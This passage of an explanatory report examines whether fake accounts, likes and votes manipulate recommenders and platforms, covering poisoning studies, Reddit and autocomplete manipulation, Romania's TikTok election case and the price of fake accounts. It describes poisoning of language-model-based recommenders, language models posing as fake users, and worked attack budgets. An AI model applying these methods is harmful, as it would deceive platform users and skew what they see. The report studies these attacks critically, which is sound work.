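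| Matrix factorisation, 2018 | MovieLens films | 59 | 9 | 1.04% | 1.25% | 1.24% |
| Matrix factorisation, 2018 | Amazon video | 4.5 | 51 | 0.01% | 41.42% | 41.58% |
| Matrix factorisation, 2020 | Amazon music | 5.7 | 88 | 0.17% | Not tested | 25.67% |
| Matrix factorisation, 2020 | Yelp | 20 | 115 | 0.15% | Not tested | 44.15% |
| Neural network, 2021 | MovieLens films | 59 | 9 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.46% |
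| Neural network, 2021 | Last.fm music | 23 | 7 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 0.68% |

The attacks had a large effect only where the fake users outnumbered the real ratings of an average item. On Amazon video, 51 fake customers gave the target about 11 times as many ratings as a typical title had. On MovieLens, there were only nine fake viewers, while the average film had 59 ratings. Fang and colleagues also suspect that sparse data makes a system easier to attack.

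The type of recommender seems to matter less. On the same MovieLens data, with 5% fake users (47 accounts), the optimised attacks reached hit rates of 1.7% on the graph-based system, 2.3% on matrix factorisation and 1.5% on the neural network. The comparison is rough, because matrix factorisation started from a higher rate and Huang's fake users rated three times as many items as Fang's. Still, the neural network's low figures are poor evidence that newer recommenders are safer, because Huang and colleagues attacked it only on relatively dense data.

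On the graph-based system, optimised profiles had roughly twice the effect of random ones. In 2018 the team tested profiles optimised for that system on matrix factorisation, to see whether they would work on a system the attacker knew nothing about. They did, but almost no better than random profiles.

When fake accounts made up less than 1% of users, their number mattered a great deal. On Yelp, Fang, Gong and Liu reached a hit rate of 6.4% with about 35 fake users and 22.6% with about 58, although a simple detector of fake profiles reduced the second figure to 4.7%. Concentrating on influential users helped only slightly, and a version of the attack that considered every real user did a little better, reaching 23.0% with 58 fake users.

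The ratings experiments give only mixed support to the idea that obscure items are easiest to promote. On Amazon video, 1% fake users multiplied the exposure of items with five or fewer ratings by about 580, compared with 33 for items picked at random. But the obscure items started with almost no exposure and ended with a hit rate of 5.8%, slightly below the 6.3% for random items. With the neural network, obscure films did better than random ones on the smaller MovieLens dataset and worse on the larger. An item's existing visitors can make it harder to promote in a system based on shared visits, but existing fans may help it in a system based on ratings.

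### Promoting one product through another

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed to promote an item with far fewer fake accounts than earlier attacks used. They argue that those attacks needed fake users equal to at least 1% of a site's real users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. That figure is too high, given what the 2020 attack achieved on Yelp with 0.3%. Their own attack uses 0.1% or 0.05%.

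The attack starts with a second product that is easier to promote to the chosen audience than the real target. This product is called a trigger item, but it works more as a bridge between the audience and the target than as the trigger of a backdoor. To reach people who like baking, the kettle maker might choose a popular stand mixer. The company's fake customers would interact with both the mixer and the kettle, and otherwise behave like bakers. The recommender then shows the mixer to more bakers and learns to associate the kettle with it.

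To choose the bridge, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on whatever data is available, which in the experiments was half of the dataset. For each candidate, the attacker runs one round of optimisation and measures how much easier the item became to promote. The attacker then adjusts the fake users' activity to minimise a combined score:

*L* = α*L*(target) + (1 − α)*L*(bridge)

Each *L* is lower when the recommender favours that item more, and α sets the balance between them. The team used α = 0.5, weighting the two items equally.

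IndirectAD was tested on three recommenders with data on Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam games and MovieLens films. Against matrix factorisation on the books data, an earlier attack left the target's hit rate in top-20 lists at zero. IndirectAD raised it to 1.14% with 0.1% fake users and 0.38% with 0.05%. With 0.1% fake users, choosing a bridge that the audience already ranked highly gave 0.53%, so the general idea works even without the careful selection.

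The attack used few fake users, but it also appears to have reached few people. On the books data, a poisoning rate of 0.05% meant five fake users. In the main comparison, every hit rate on that data, including the 0.38%, is a multiple of about 0.095%. This suggests an audience of roughly 1,050 people, so 0.38% would be four of them. The people in the audience also had similar tastes. When the team chose the audience at random, the hit rate at 0.05% poisoning fell to 0.01%.

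The smallest effects are also hard to tell from chance. On MovieLens, 0.05% meant a single fake user, who appeared to raise the hit rate from 5.8% to 6.2%. But the hit rate varied slightly more than that between runs with no attack, from 5.4% to 5.8%. In another test on the books data, with what appear to be the same settings as the random-audience test, Mao and colleagues report 0.19% for IndirectAD and 0.15% for the earlier attack, a gap well within the variation between runs. Their evidence is stronger at 0.1%, where IndirectAD reached 0.74% in that test and the earlier attack 0.31%. Using a bridge probably makes each fake account more effective, but these results don't show that 500 accounts could noticeably promote a product on a site with a million users.

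### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders are adapted from language models. In one design, each item has a short code made of tokens, and the model writes the code of the next item a user is likely to want, much as a chatbot writes the next word. In *AlignPoison* (2026), Zhang, Duan and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, attacked a recommender of this kind built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added fake user histories that made up 1% of the training data. Each history listed random items, then a popular item, then the item they wanted to promote.

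Among real users whose last item was the popular one, the share of top-ten lists that included the target rose by 43.3 percentage points on Amazon industrial supplies, 33.5 on office products and 9.8 on short videos. When the fake histories left out the popular item, the gains were 0.1, 0.0 and 1.3 points. The team could increase the effect by replacing the random items in the fake histories with items after which the recommender already tended to suggest the popular one. This version beat rival attacks by up to 16.3 points.

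These figures can't be compared with the hit rates in the earlier studies, because they cover only people who have just viewed one particular product. If 1% of shoppers have just looked at the popular toaster, a gain of 43 points among them is less than half a point across the whole site. That might still be enough for the kettle maker, since people shopping for toasters are good prospects. The attack is essentially the one on shared visits, aimed at a system that learns what people view next.

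Other recommenders give a language model the titles of the items a person has viewed and ask it to predict the next one. An attacker can therefore change the wording of titles as well as the viewing activity. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows neither the model nor the instructions the company gives it. The attacker can see some users' public activity, request a limited number of recommendations and open a few fake accounts.

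The attacker infers a likely set of instructions from the recommendations that come back and trains a copy of the system. The attacker then rewords the target's title to imitate popular products without changing its meaning, and uses the copy to produce plausible histories for the fake accounts. Zhao and colleagues report that this gave unpopular items more exposure than earlier attacks did. A seller can do the rewording without fake accounts by openly editing the listing. The boundary between this kind of attack and ordinary marketing is also unclear.

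The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Agent4SR, a system in which language models act as fake users, interacting with items in a human-like way while giving false ratings to the target item. Such fake users could be harder to distinguish from real ones than accounts that rate items at random.

### Would this work on a large platform?

The ratings studies used datasets with between about 700 and 32,000 users, so a 1% attack needed at most a few hundred fake accounts. On a platform with 100 million users, the same rate would require a million. It is not clear whether an attacker would need to match the percentage or only the number of accounts. Souly and colleagues tested the equivalent question for language models, but none of the ratings studies held the number of fake users fixed while adding real ones.

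The arithmetic of shared visits suggests that the number of fake accounts matters more than their share of all users, and that their effect depends on the size of the competing items' audience. If so, the effect could differ between products on the same site. A few hundred fake customers could greatly change the ratings of an obscure kettle that competes with other little-known kettles, but make no visible difference to a bestselling phone. Mao and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about industrial platforms.

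Fake ratings can still work when the attacker knows less than many of these studies assume. Many experiments let the attacker see every rating or the design of the recommender, which is another common objection to them. But Huang and colleagues found that an attacker who saw only 30% of the ratings in the larger MovieLens dataset reached a hit rate of 0.92%, compared with 0.99% for one who saw them all. The random profiles that did so well on Amazon video need hardly any knowledge.

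A stronger objection is that large platforms use many more signals than ratings or views. Amazon's switch to purchases shows how much this can help, because a fake purchase costs far more than a fake page view. But platforms still use shared behaviour. *The Like Trap* (2026) cites engineering publications from Pinterest and Twitter as evidence that real systems use similarity based on likes. Still, if such a score is only one input among many, faking it might get the kettle considered for a shopper's list but not shown.

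The tests on public datasets also stop once the item appears on people's lists, so their hit rates don't measure how people's reactions would affect later recommendations on a live site. A recommender that learns from clicks might stop showing the kettle if shoppers ignored it, unless the company kept supplying fake clicks. If shoppers liked the kettle, their genuine clicks could keep it on the list after the fake accounts were gone.

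## Do fake likes, votes and searches work on live platforms?

Fake engagement has changed what people see on live platforms, but researchers have rarely measured by how much. The best evidence is a randomised experiment in which one early up-vote raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. Researchers have also used fake accounts to move Reddit posts up and down, and in a large study of Google's search suggestions, they judged about one in 200 to be manipulated. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, TikTok removed more than 27,000 fake accounts that had promoted a nationalist party and the first-round winner, but there is no public estimate of how many people saw his videos because of those accounts.

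A fake vote can improve an item's ranking, so that more people see it. It can also raise the number displayed beside the item, which may sway people who would have seen it anyway. The fake visits that Yang's team made to YouTube and Amazon tested only the effect on ranking. If a platform ignores suspicious votes in its ranking but includes them in the displayed count, they may still sway people who see the item.

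### One early up-vote

*Social influence bias*, published by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor in *Science* in 2013, tested how people react to a visible score. The experiment took place on a live news-discussion site that worked much like Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. It ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments an extra up-vote or down-vote at the start and left the rest alone. Choosing at random let them separate the score's effect on later votes from the effect of the comment's quality, which is hard to do with ordinary data.

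The extra up-vote made people 32% more likely to up-vote the comment. If 5% of readers would normally have done so, the figure would rise to 6.6%. These votes attracted others, and final scores were 25% higher on average. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so the extra up-vote could not have worked by moving a comment to a better position.

False down-votes did not build up in the same way, because other users corrected the score by up-voting the comment. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the results to a mix of changed opinions, more people voting, and a general tendency on the site to up-vote. The size of the effect also depended on the topic and on whether the reader was viewing a friend's or an enemy's opinion.

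A 25% rise adds one point to a comment that would otherwise have finished with four. That wouldn't help the kettle maker much, but it costs almost nothing and the company could repeat it under many comments. The experiment didn't test what happens when someone adds 50 votes at once. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that early ratings affect where later ones end up. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, however, argues that better options usually catch up, even when people start by following the crowd towards a worse one.

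### Votes that also change the ranking

On Reddit, a post's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes, and each account can vote once on each post. The score also helps to decide where the post appears. In ranking code that Reddit once made public, a post with a positive score *s*, submitted *t* seconds after a fixed date, was ranked by

log₁₀(*s*) + *t*/45,000

Under Reddit's earlier ranking formula, raising a post's score from 1 to 10 helped it as much as raising it from 10 to 100, or as posting it 12.5 hours later. The first increase takes nine fake accounts and the second takes 90. Reddit's ranking has since changed, but any logarithmic formula makes the first few votes the most valuable.

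Collins, in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, describes experiments that added one random vote to Reddit posts. One up-vote increased a post's score, as on Muchnik's site, but unlike on that site, one down-vote also had a substantial influence. A likely reason is that a down-voted post on Reddit also loses its place on the page, so fewer people see it and can correct the vote.

Another team used fake accounts to change the ranking of Reddit posts, in research funded by the broadcaster Radio Free Asia. According to Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts*, the team easily got posts onto the front page of a forum about computer security. It had less success on the world news forum, where many more real people were voting, but it could still reduce a post's score from 70 to 30. Under Reddit's old ranking formula, that drop has the same effect as making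 the post about four and a half hours older.

These tests show that a small group of accounts could control what appeared on a small forum. They are weaker evidence about how many extra readers a post gained, because the team chose which posts to promote and some of those posts might have done well anyway. For the kettle maker, a forum about kitchen appliances would be a much easier target than one about world news. It may also be more useful, since AI-written answers often draw on Reddit threads.

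### Clicks on search results

The antitrust case against Google showed that its ranking learns from 13 months of users' clicks. This gives attackers a reason to try fake clicks, but it isn't evidence that they work. The case concerned how much Google benefits from real users' behaviour, and it provides little evidence of how many fake clicks get past Google's checks.

By a rough calculation, pages with few clicks would be the most exposed. Suppose Google counted every click equally. A page that gets 100 clicks a month would have 1,300 in the 13 months of data, so 1,300 fake clicks would double its total. A page with 100,000 clicks a month would need 1.3 million. Google also looks at how long visitors stay, so fake visitors would have to linger too.

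### Suggested searches

The evidence of manipulation is better for autocomplete, the list of suggestions that appears as someone types a query. Search engines build this list largely from what earlier users typed, so an outsider who submits the same query many times can push it onto the list. Rare queries are easiest to exploit because they have little competition. The kettle maker might need only a few dozen searches to make its brand appear after "best kettle for a narrowboat", but to appear after "best kettle" it would have to outnumber thousands of people looking for other things.

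Wang, Mi and colleagues, in *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), measured how common manipulated search suggestions were. They collected 114 million suggestions and used language-analysis software to flag those whose meaning didn't fit the words that prompted them. They then ran only the flagged ones as searches and checked the results for signs of abuse. They concluded that 0.48% of the Google suggestions they collected were manipulated. Criminals and promotion companies used the technique, and some of the manipulated suggestions led people to malware.

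The researchers could not see Google's query logs, so they inferred manipulation from the suggestions and the pages behind them. They therefore could not tell how many fake searches each suggestion took or how many attempts failed. Their figure also dates from 2018, and Google may have improved its defences since then. Still, it suggests that outsiders changed a live search engine's output hundreds of thousands of times. There is far less field evidence for fake clicks.

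It is less clear how much the suggestions influence people. Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who studies search data, found that people asked an antisemitic question about 10% less often in the 12 months after Google stopped suggesting it than in the 12 months before. There was no comparison group, so other events could have contributed to the fall. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* concludes that, without an audit, nobody can say exactly how such features work or affect users.

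### Romania's 2024 presidential election

On 24 November 2024, the independent candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Less than a month earlier, polls had put him below 1%. Ten days after the vote, President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports from the country's security agencies (Agerpres, *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania*, 2024). One of these, the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), attributed his rise to a coordinated campaign that exploited TikTok's recommendations.

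The intelligence service, the SRI, described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Several other counts have circulated since, and they cover different things. Šlerka (2025) collected most of them in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook*.

| Accounts | Who reported them | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | The SRI | Accounts it linked directly to Georgescu's campaign |
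| More than 20,000 | Romanian prosecutors | Accounts created in 2022 and 2023, which posted over 2.1 million comments supporting him |
| 27,217 | TikTok | One fake network, removed in December 2024, that promoted him and the nationalist party AUR |
| 1,183 | TikTok, quoted by the SRI | Accounts that used the same campaign hashtag in all their videos |
| 266,000 | TikTok | All fake accounts it deleted in Romania from September to December 2024, whatever they promoted |

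The SRI had limited evidence that the 25,000 accounts formed a network. Its stronger evidence was that the accounts did very little until 11 November and then became active together. It also found that the accounts did not share internet addresses and took this as a sign that their operators were hiding the connection between them, but 25,000 unconnected supporters would also have had separate addresses.

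TikTok at first disputed the allegation, telling the European Commission on 7 December 2024 that it had neither found nor received evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. The reply became public in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, who accuse the Commission of censorship and present the reply as undercutting the case for Russian interference. However, TikTok also reported removing the network of 27,217 accounts in December 2024. The two statements are compatible if TikTok found the network after 7 December, or if it found no link between the network and the campaign itself. TikTok said that the people behind the network had used a seller of fake engagement, but this does not identify the customer.

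### Why the court annulled the vote

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, before the second round. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) reports that the decision was unanimous and relied partly on the intelligence findings. The court held that breaches of electoral law had made the vote less fair, the candidates' opportunities less equal, and the campaign and its funding less transparent. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, while the SRI reported that one supporter had given more than €1 million on TikTok.

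Šlerka points out that the court did not examine how the campaign affected TikTok's algorithm or people's votes. Unequal conditions were enough to annul the election, so the judgment is not evidence that fake accounts won Georgescu the first round.

Critics doubt that the documents justified such a drastic step. An opinion article, Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), argues that the documents contained few concrete facts and no suggestion of foreign funding. The facts it lists include 797 accounts older than the TikTok brand, about 1,100 people in a Telegram group, and payments to influencers of a kind common in election campaigns. Šlerka also wrote in May 2025 that nobody had proved Russian involvement. But Romania's new president, Nicușor Dan, maintained in February 2026 that Russia had interfered as part of a broader campaign against European democracies, as Ernst (2026) reports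 in *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections*. Who organised the accounts is a separate question from whether they worked.

### What drove the recommendations?

The 27,217 fake accounts in the TikTok network had only 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three each, and they posted more comments than videos. If the network increased Georgescu's reach, it probably did so by commenting on other people's videos. Those comments could have raised the engagement that the recommender measured for the videos, and made him look more popular to anyone who read them.

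Real supporters also coordinated through a Telegram channel, where organisers told volunteers which videos and hashtags to post and how to keep TikTok from recognising copied material. TikTok said that 76 of the 1,183 accounts that used the same hashtag in every video existed only to promote Georgescu, and it linked most of the others to real people posting voluntarily. A recommender may treat a thousand organised fans the same as a thousand fake accounts, although only the fake accounts misrepresent how many people are involved.

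Money also helped to spread Georgescu's name. TikTok confirmed that one user paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to people whose accounts promoted him. Prosecutors later charged a businessman with bribing 265 voters, mostly through virtual gifts, which viewers can send during live broadcasts and recipients can exchange for cash.

A public relations agency commissioned a separate campaign for the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The campaign used about 130 influencers with a combined eight million followers. The agency said that somebody changed the hashtags without its involvement, and hundreds of comments supporting Georgescu then appeared under the influencers' posts. The marketing platform that ran the campaign denied working for him. The National Liberal Party may have paid to reach an audience whose attention the comments then drew to Georgescu.

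TikTok's own rules may also have helped Georgescu. The SRI reported that TikTok classified posts from the network as entertainment and showed them without restriction, while it heavily filtered other candidates' posts. If that is right, Georgescu could have gained a large advantage without any fake likes. The SRI presented this as part of the same campaign, but mislabelling political videos is a different weakness from counting fake engagement as real, and it needs a different remedy.

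Many people were also genuinely interested in Georgescu. His account grew from about 20,000 followers to more than 540,000 during November, and his videos gained 52 million views in the week beginning 18 November. In a survey of Romanian TikTok users aged 18 to 35, 73% said they had seen content about him often or very often. Hashtags associated with him gained another 1.7 billion views between 6 December and 27 January, after the annulment had made him famous. Šlerka thinks Georgescu succeeded mainly because he appealed to young Romanians who distrusted the country's politicians.

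These explanations could all be partly true. Fake comments might have caused the recommender to show a video to a few thousand more people, whose real likes then helped it reach a million. In that case, almost all the views would be genuine, even though the video would have spread very little without the fake comments. The video might also have spread just as far without them, and the public data are consistent with both possibilities.

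### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. According to *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the Commission is examining whether TikTok did enough to protect its recommender from coordinated fake activity and automated manipulation. It is also examining TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content. In both areas, it is considering whether TikTok took account of the language and circumstances of each country's elections.

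The case was still open on 8 October 2026, when a Commission spokesman said TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission had not found TikTok in breach or decided on a penalty (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). The spokesman said the Commission was also gathering evidence from other European elections. The law sets no deadline for a decision.

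The Commission has made more progress in a separate investigation of TikTok. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that the app's addictive design broke the law. According to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), the Commission made a further finding on 6 November about the risk that recommendations lead children and vulnerable users to harmful material, and TikTok rejected that finding as "fundamentally inaccurate". Neither finding concerns the Romanian election.

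Even a European Commission decision against TikTok over Romania might not show how much the fake accounts mattered. The Commission has to establish whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced a risk. It could find that TikTok failed to do so without proving that anyone successfully exploited it, much as the court could annul the vote without measuring the effect on voters.

### Why cause and effect are hard to prove

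The largest numbers in the Romanian case are TikTok's own removal figures, which don't measure influence. TikTok prevented or removed at least 63.8 million fake likes in Romania between September and December 2024. This total combines likes that TikTok blocked immediately, which never reached the recommender, with likes that it removed later, which may already have affected recommendations. It also excludes fake likes that TikTok failed to detect, so a high total could mean a powerful attack, a good defence or both.

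On 3 December, TikTok told a European Parliament committee that it had removed 66,000 fake accounts aimed at Romanians since September (Euronews, 2024). It later gave a total of 266,000 for September to December. If it counted the accounts the same way both times, it removed about three quarters of them after 3 December, more than a week after the first round of voting.

To estimate the effect of the fake engagement, an investigator would need records of what TikTok showed each user and of the likes, comments and viewing times that its recommender used. They could then recalculate the recommendations without the fake interactions and see which videos would no longer have been recommended. This would still underestimate the effect, because any genuine likes that the fake ones had attracted would remain in the data. TikTok holds the records, and the Commission has ordered it to preserve data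 related to election risks and can request access to its algorithms, so this calculation is at least possible.

Independent researchers have much less data. The SRI noted that TikTok's official data service provides less data than researchers can collect by copying public pages. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to TikTok's public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. Researchers can set up test accounts and record what TikTok recommends, but they can't tell from a skewed feed whether fake engagement, real popularity or the platform's own rules skewed it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their results quickly go out of date. Researchers also can't use new test accounts to find out what Romanians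 saw in November 2024.

A platform could learn more by running a randomised test in which it leaves suspected fake votes out of the ranking for half of its users, then compares what the two halves see. This would isolate the votes' effect on the ranking, much as Muchnik's experiment isolated the effect of a visible score. But the platform would have to run the test while the fake votes were arriving and knowingly leave half of its users exposed to them, which would be hard to defend during an election.

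## What do fake accounts cost, and how far do they carry an attack?

Fake accounts are so cheap that price rarely deters attackers. In late 2025, a basic account on most large social networks cost between 1 and 12 euro cents. At the price of a Facebook account, an attacker could add 10,000 fake users, equal to 1% of a million real ones, for about €1,400, allowing for accounts the platform deletes. Making those accounts behave like customers, or building an audience for them, can cost far more. All the covert influence networks Meta described in August 2026 used AI, but some had only a few hundred followers.

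### Why one person can be many users

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the classic analysis of fake identities, concerns computer networks that rely on redundancy for protection. Such a network might keep copies of a file on five machines so that one faulty machine does no harm. If one person secretly runs all five, the copies give no protection.

Douceur argued that, without a central authority to certify identities, one member of a network can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate. For example, a network could make each member solve a puzzle that takes one computer an hour, but someone with a hundred computers could then pass as a hundred members. Someone with a single computer could also pass as many members if the network tested them at different times.

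A central authority solves the problem only if it gives each person exactly one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method of ensuring this. Social networks and online shops do have an authority, the company that runs them, but many ask new users for little more than a phone number or an email address. Extra identities then cost something but remain possible, and an attacker can budget for them:

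cost = *N*(*p* + *u*)/*s*

*N* is the number of accounts the attack needs, *p* is the price of each account, *u* is the upkeep of each, and *s* is the share that survive detection long enough to count. Upkeep includes internet connections that make the accounts look unrelated, activity that makes them look human, and the operator's time. If half the accounts disappear too early, the attacker has to buy twice as many.

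A platform that finds one fake account can sometimes use it to find the rest, but the formula treats each account's risk as independent. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a gift-card fraud involving more than 500,000 accounts and pages, in which a small number of devices connected to a very large number of accounts. Once investigators notice a link like that, *s* can quickly drop to almost zero.

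### The price of a phone number

Most platforms text new users a code to check that a person is signing up. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and the *Science* paper *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describe an index, launched in December 2025, that tracks what these sellers charge for codes from more than 500 platforms.

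In the year to July 2025, the average code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Japan's high prices do little to protect Japanese Facebook users, because an account registered with a cheap Russian number can post about any country. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display their phone numbers, so a campaign there needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, average prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the Cambridge team found no such pattern on Facebook or Instagram. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns caused the rises, although the price data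 don't identify the buyers.

A verification code doesn't guarantee a working account. When the team tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which are cheap but which many platforms now block. If a buyer has to pay for failures, a 10-cent code costs about 48 cents per working account at a 21% success rate and about 11 cents at 90%.

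### What NATO's researchers bought

Many attackers never open accounts themselves, because they can pay for likes from accounts somebody else controls. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia have tested this market in most years since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round. The researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 of their own accounts between September and November 2025, then ordered engagement for them from ten sellers.

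The researchers received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and identified 30,011 fake accounts behind the activity. They report a cost of €252, or about a quarter of a cent per action, but they give the same total for a separate test on adverts, so the figure may not be exact.

The table combines their account prices with the share of accounts that survived on each platform several weeks later. The last column divides the price by that share.

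| Platform | Price of an account | Accounts left after five weeks | Engagement left after four weeks | Price per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 78% | 84% | 1 cent |
| X | 1.3 cents | 18% | 43% | 7 cents |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 96% | 68% or 83% | 8 cents |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 61% | 79% | 14 cents |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 45% | 56% | 15 cents |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 45% | 100% | 26 cents |
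| VKontakte | 71.5 cents | 4% | 70% | €18 |

(The report gives two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok.) The final column is an estimate because it combines prices from three account markets with survival rates for the accounts that delivered the engagement. Still, it shows that price alone can be misleading. An X account cost less than a fifth as much as a TikTok account, but X deleted so many that the estimated cost per surviving account was about the same on both platforms.

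The platforms removed an average of 50% of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. But deleting an account doesn't always delete what it did. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the accounts and left 70% of the engagement in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. A recommender that learns from stored likes could keep learning from the likes of deleted accounts, so an attacker would care about how many likes survive rather than how many accounts do.

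The likes may not have to last long either. Sellers delivered about three quarters of the orders within 72 hours, soon enough to affect a post while people are still reading it. In 2024, 96% arrived in that time, and the researchers take the slowdown as a sign of better defences.

Sellers use the same accounts for different buyers. In the test, each account made only two or three of the likes, comments and shares the researchers ordered. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, but some also boosted politicians and videos of Chinese missiles. Reusing accounts keeps prices low, but it also gives a platform more evidence that the accounts are fake, since few real people would be interested in everything a seller's customers want to promote.

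The sums involved are small. One payment address belonging to a seller thought to be in Russia received 681 payments averaging $390, or about $265,000 in total, over 26 months. The seller probably had other addresses, so its total income may have been much higher.

### A billion removals in three months

Facebook looks much better defended in Meta's own figures than in the NATO test. Meta told the British Parliament that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught. Meta estimates that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users that quarter, up from 4% the quarter before.

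If Facebook has around two billion daily users, 5% is 100 million, less than a tenth of the number Meta removed in those three months, so most fake accounts probably don't last long. Meta reports in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that it detects millions a day, often within minutes of their creation, and blocks millions of other attempts to create them, which it leaves out of its totals. An account that reaches a buyer has usually survived this early removal, and its price has to cover the seller's losses on the ones that didn't. In the cost formula, *s* covers only what happens after the sale.

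Meta's removal totals, like TikTok's for Romania, are a poor guide to how well its defences work. They fell from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, then rose again. Meta also counts some harmless profiles as fake, such as a personal profile for a pet.

### An attack on a service with a million users

Suppose the kettle maker wants to influence recommendations on a shopping site with a million real users. Fake accounts there cost 8.6 cents each and 61% of them survive, as on Facebook, and we leave out upkeep costs for now.

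To add fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, the company needs 10,000 surviving accounts. It has to buy about 16,400 (10,000/0.61), which costs €1,410. To reach 0.05%, it needs 500 surviving accounts and has to buy 820, for €70. If accounts on the site were as expensive and short-lived as on VKontakte, the same attacks would cost about €179,000 and €8,900. A platform's defences can therefore make an attack more than a hundred times as expensive.

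The cheaper attack may achieve very little, since in the IndirectAD experiments the effects of 0.05% fake users were hard to tell from chance. But if the site recommends products based on shared visits, the 162 accounts that would put the kettle on the toaster's page would cost only about €23.

Upkeep can easily exceed the price of the accounts. An extra ten cents per account adds €1,640 to the 1% attack, more than doubling its cost. If the site counts only purchases, every fake customer has to buy something. The kettle maker is the seller, so it gets most of its money back. But if the site keeps €4.50 from each €30 kettle, the commission on 16,400 purchases comes to about €74,000, far more than the accounts themselves cost, and the kettle maker also has to pay for postage.

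### What language models change

Platforms used to catch many fake accounts because they posted the same comments. A person can write only so many different comments, so operators copied the same few across hundreds of accounts. Language models remove that limit. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that, after the initial setup, ran without human help. It wrote posts, made pictures of the same invented person, turned some of the pictures into videos, and published everything on all the platforms in their test.

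For the same report, the monitoring company Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with newer ones. The older accounts posted often, relied on hashtags and interacted mainly with each other. The newer ones post less and reach the existing audiences of journalists and influencers by commenting under their posts, in words that fit the conversation. Among 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra judged 22% to be fake. That figure depends on Cyabra's own methods, and such judgments become less certain as fake accounts become more realistic.

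Every covert influence network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI. One for-hire operation based in Israel ran main accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child" and used it to raise engagement so that the platforms would show the main accounts to more people. An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 was similarly divided into "creators" and "amplifiers", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

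Operators also use language models for routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Such scripts follow fixed instructions. Operators could instead give AI agents a goal and let them decide what each account says and when, which would produce fewer of the identical, closely timed posts that reveal scripted networks. Meta had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively, and at least one network in its report still posted the same material from different accounts in quick succession.

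Meta says that it found these networks through their behaviour and technical traces, and that such methods still work against operations that use AI. This is encouraging, but Meta can only report the networks it found.

### Followers are harder to buy

Sceptics reply that influence campaigns mainly lacked accounts with a history, an audience and people's trust. They say text was never scarce, because comments were already easy to write. Four of the networks in Meta's report give this view some support. The follower counts combine Facebook and Instagram, so they may include some people twice.

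| Network | Accounts and pages removed | Advertising | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, posing as a think tank | 24 | $6,400 | About 400 |
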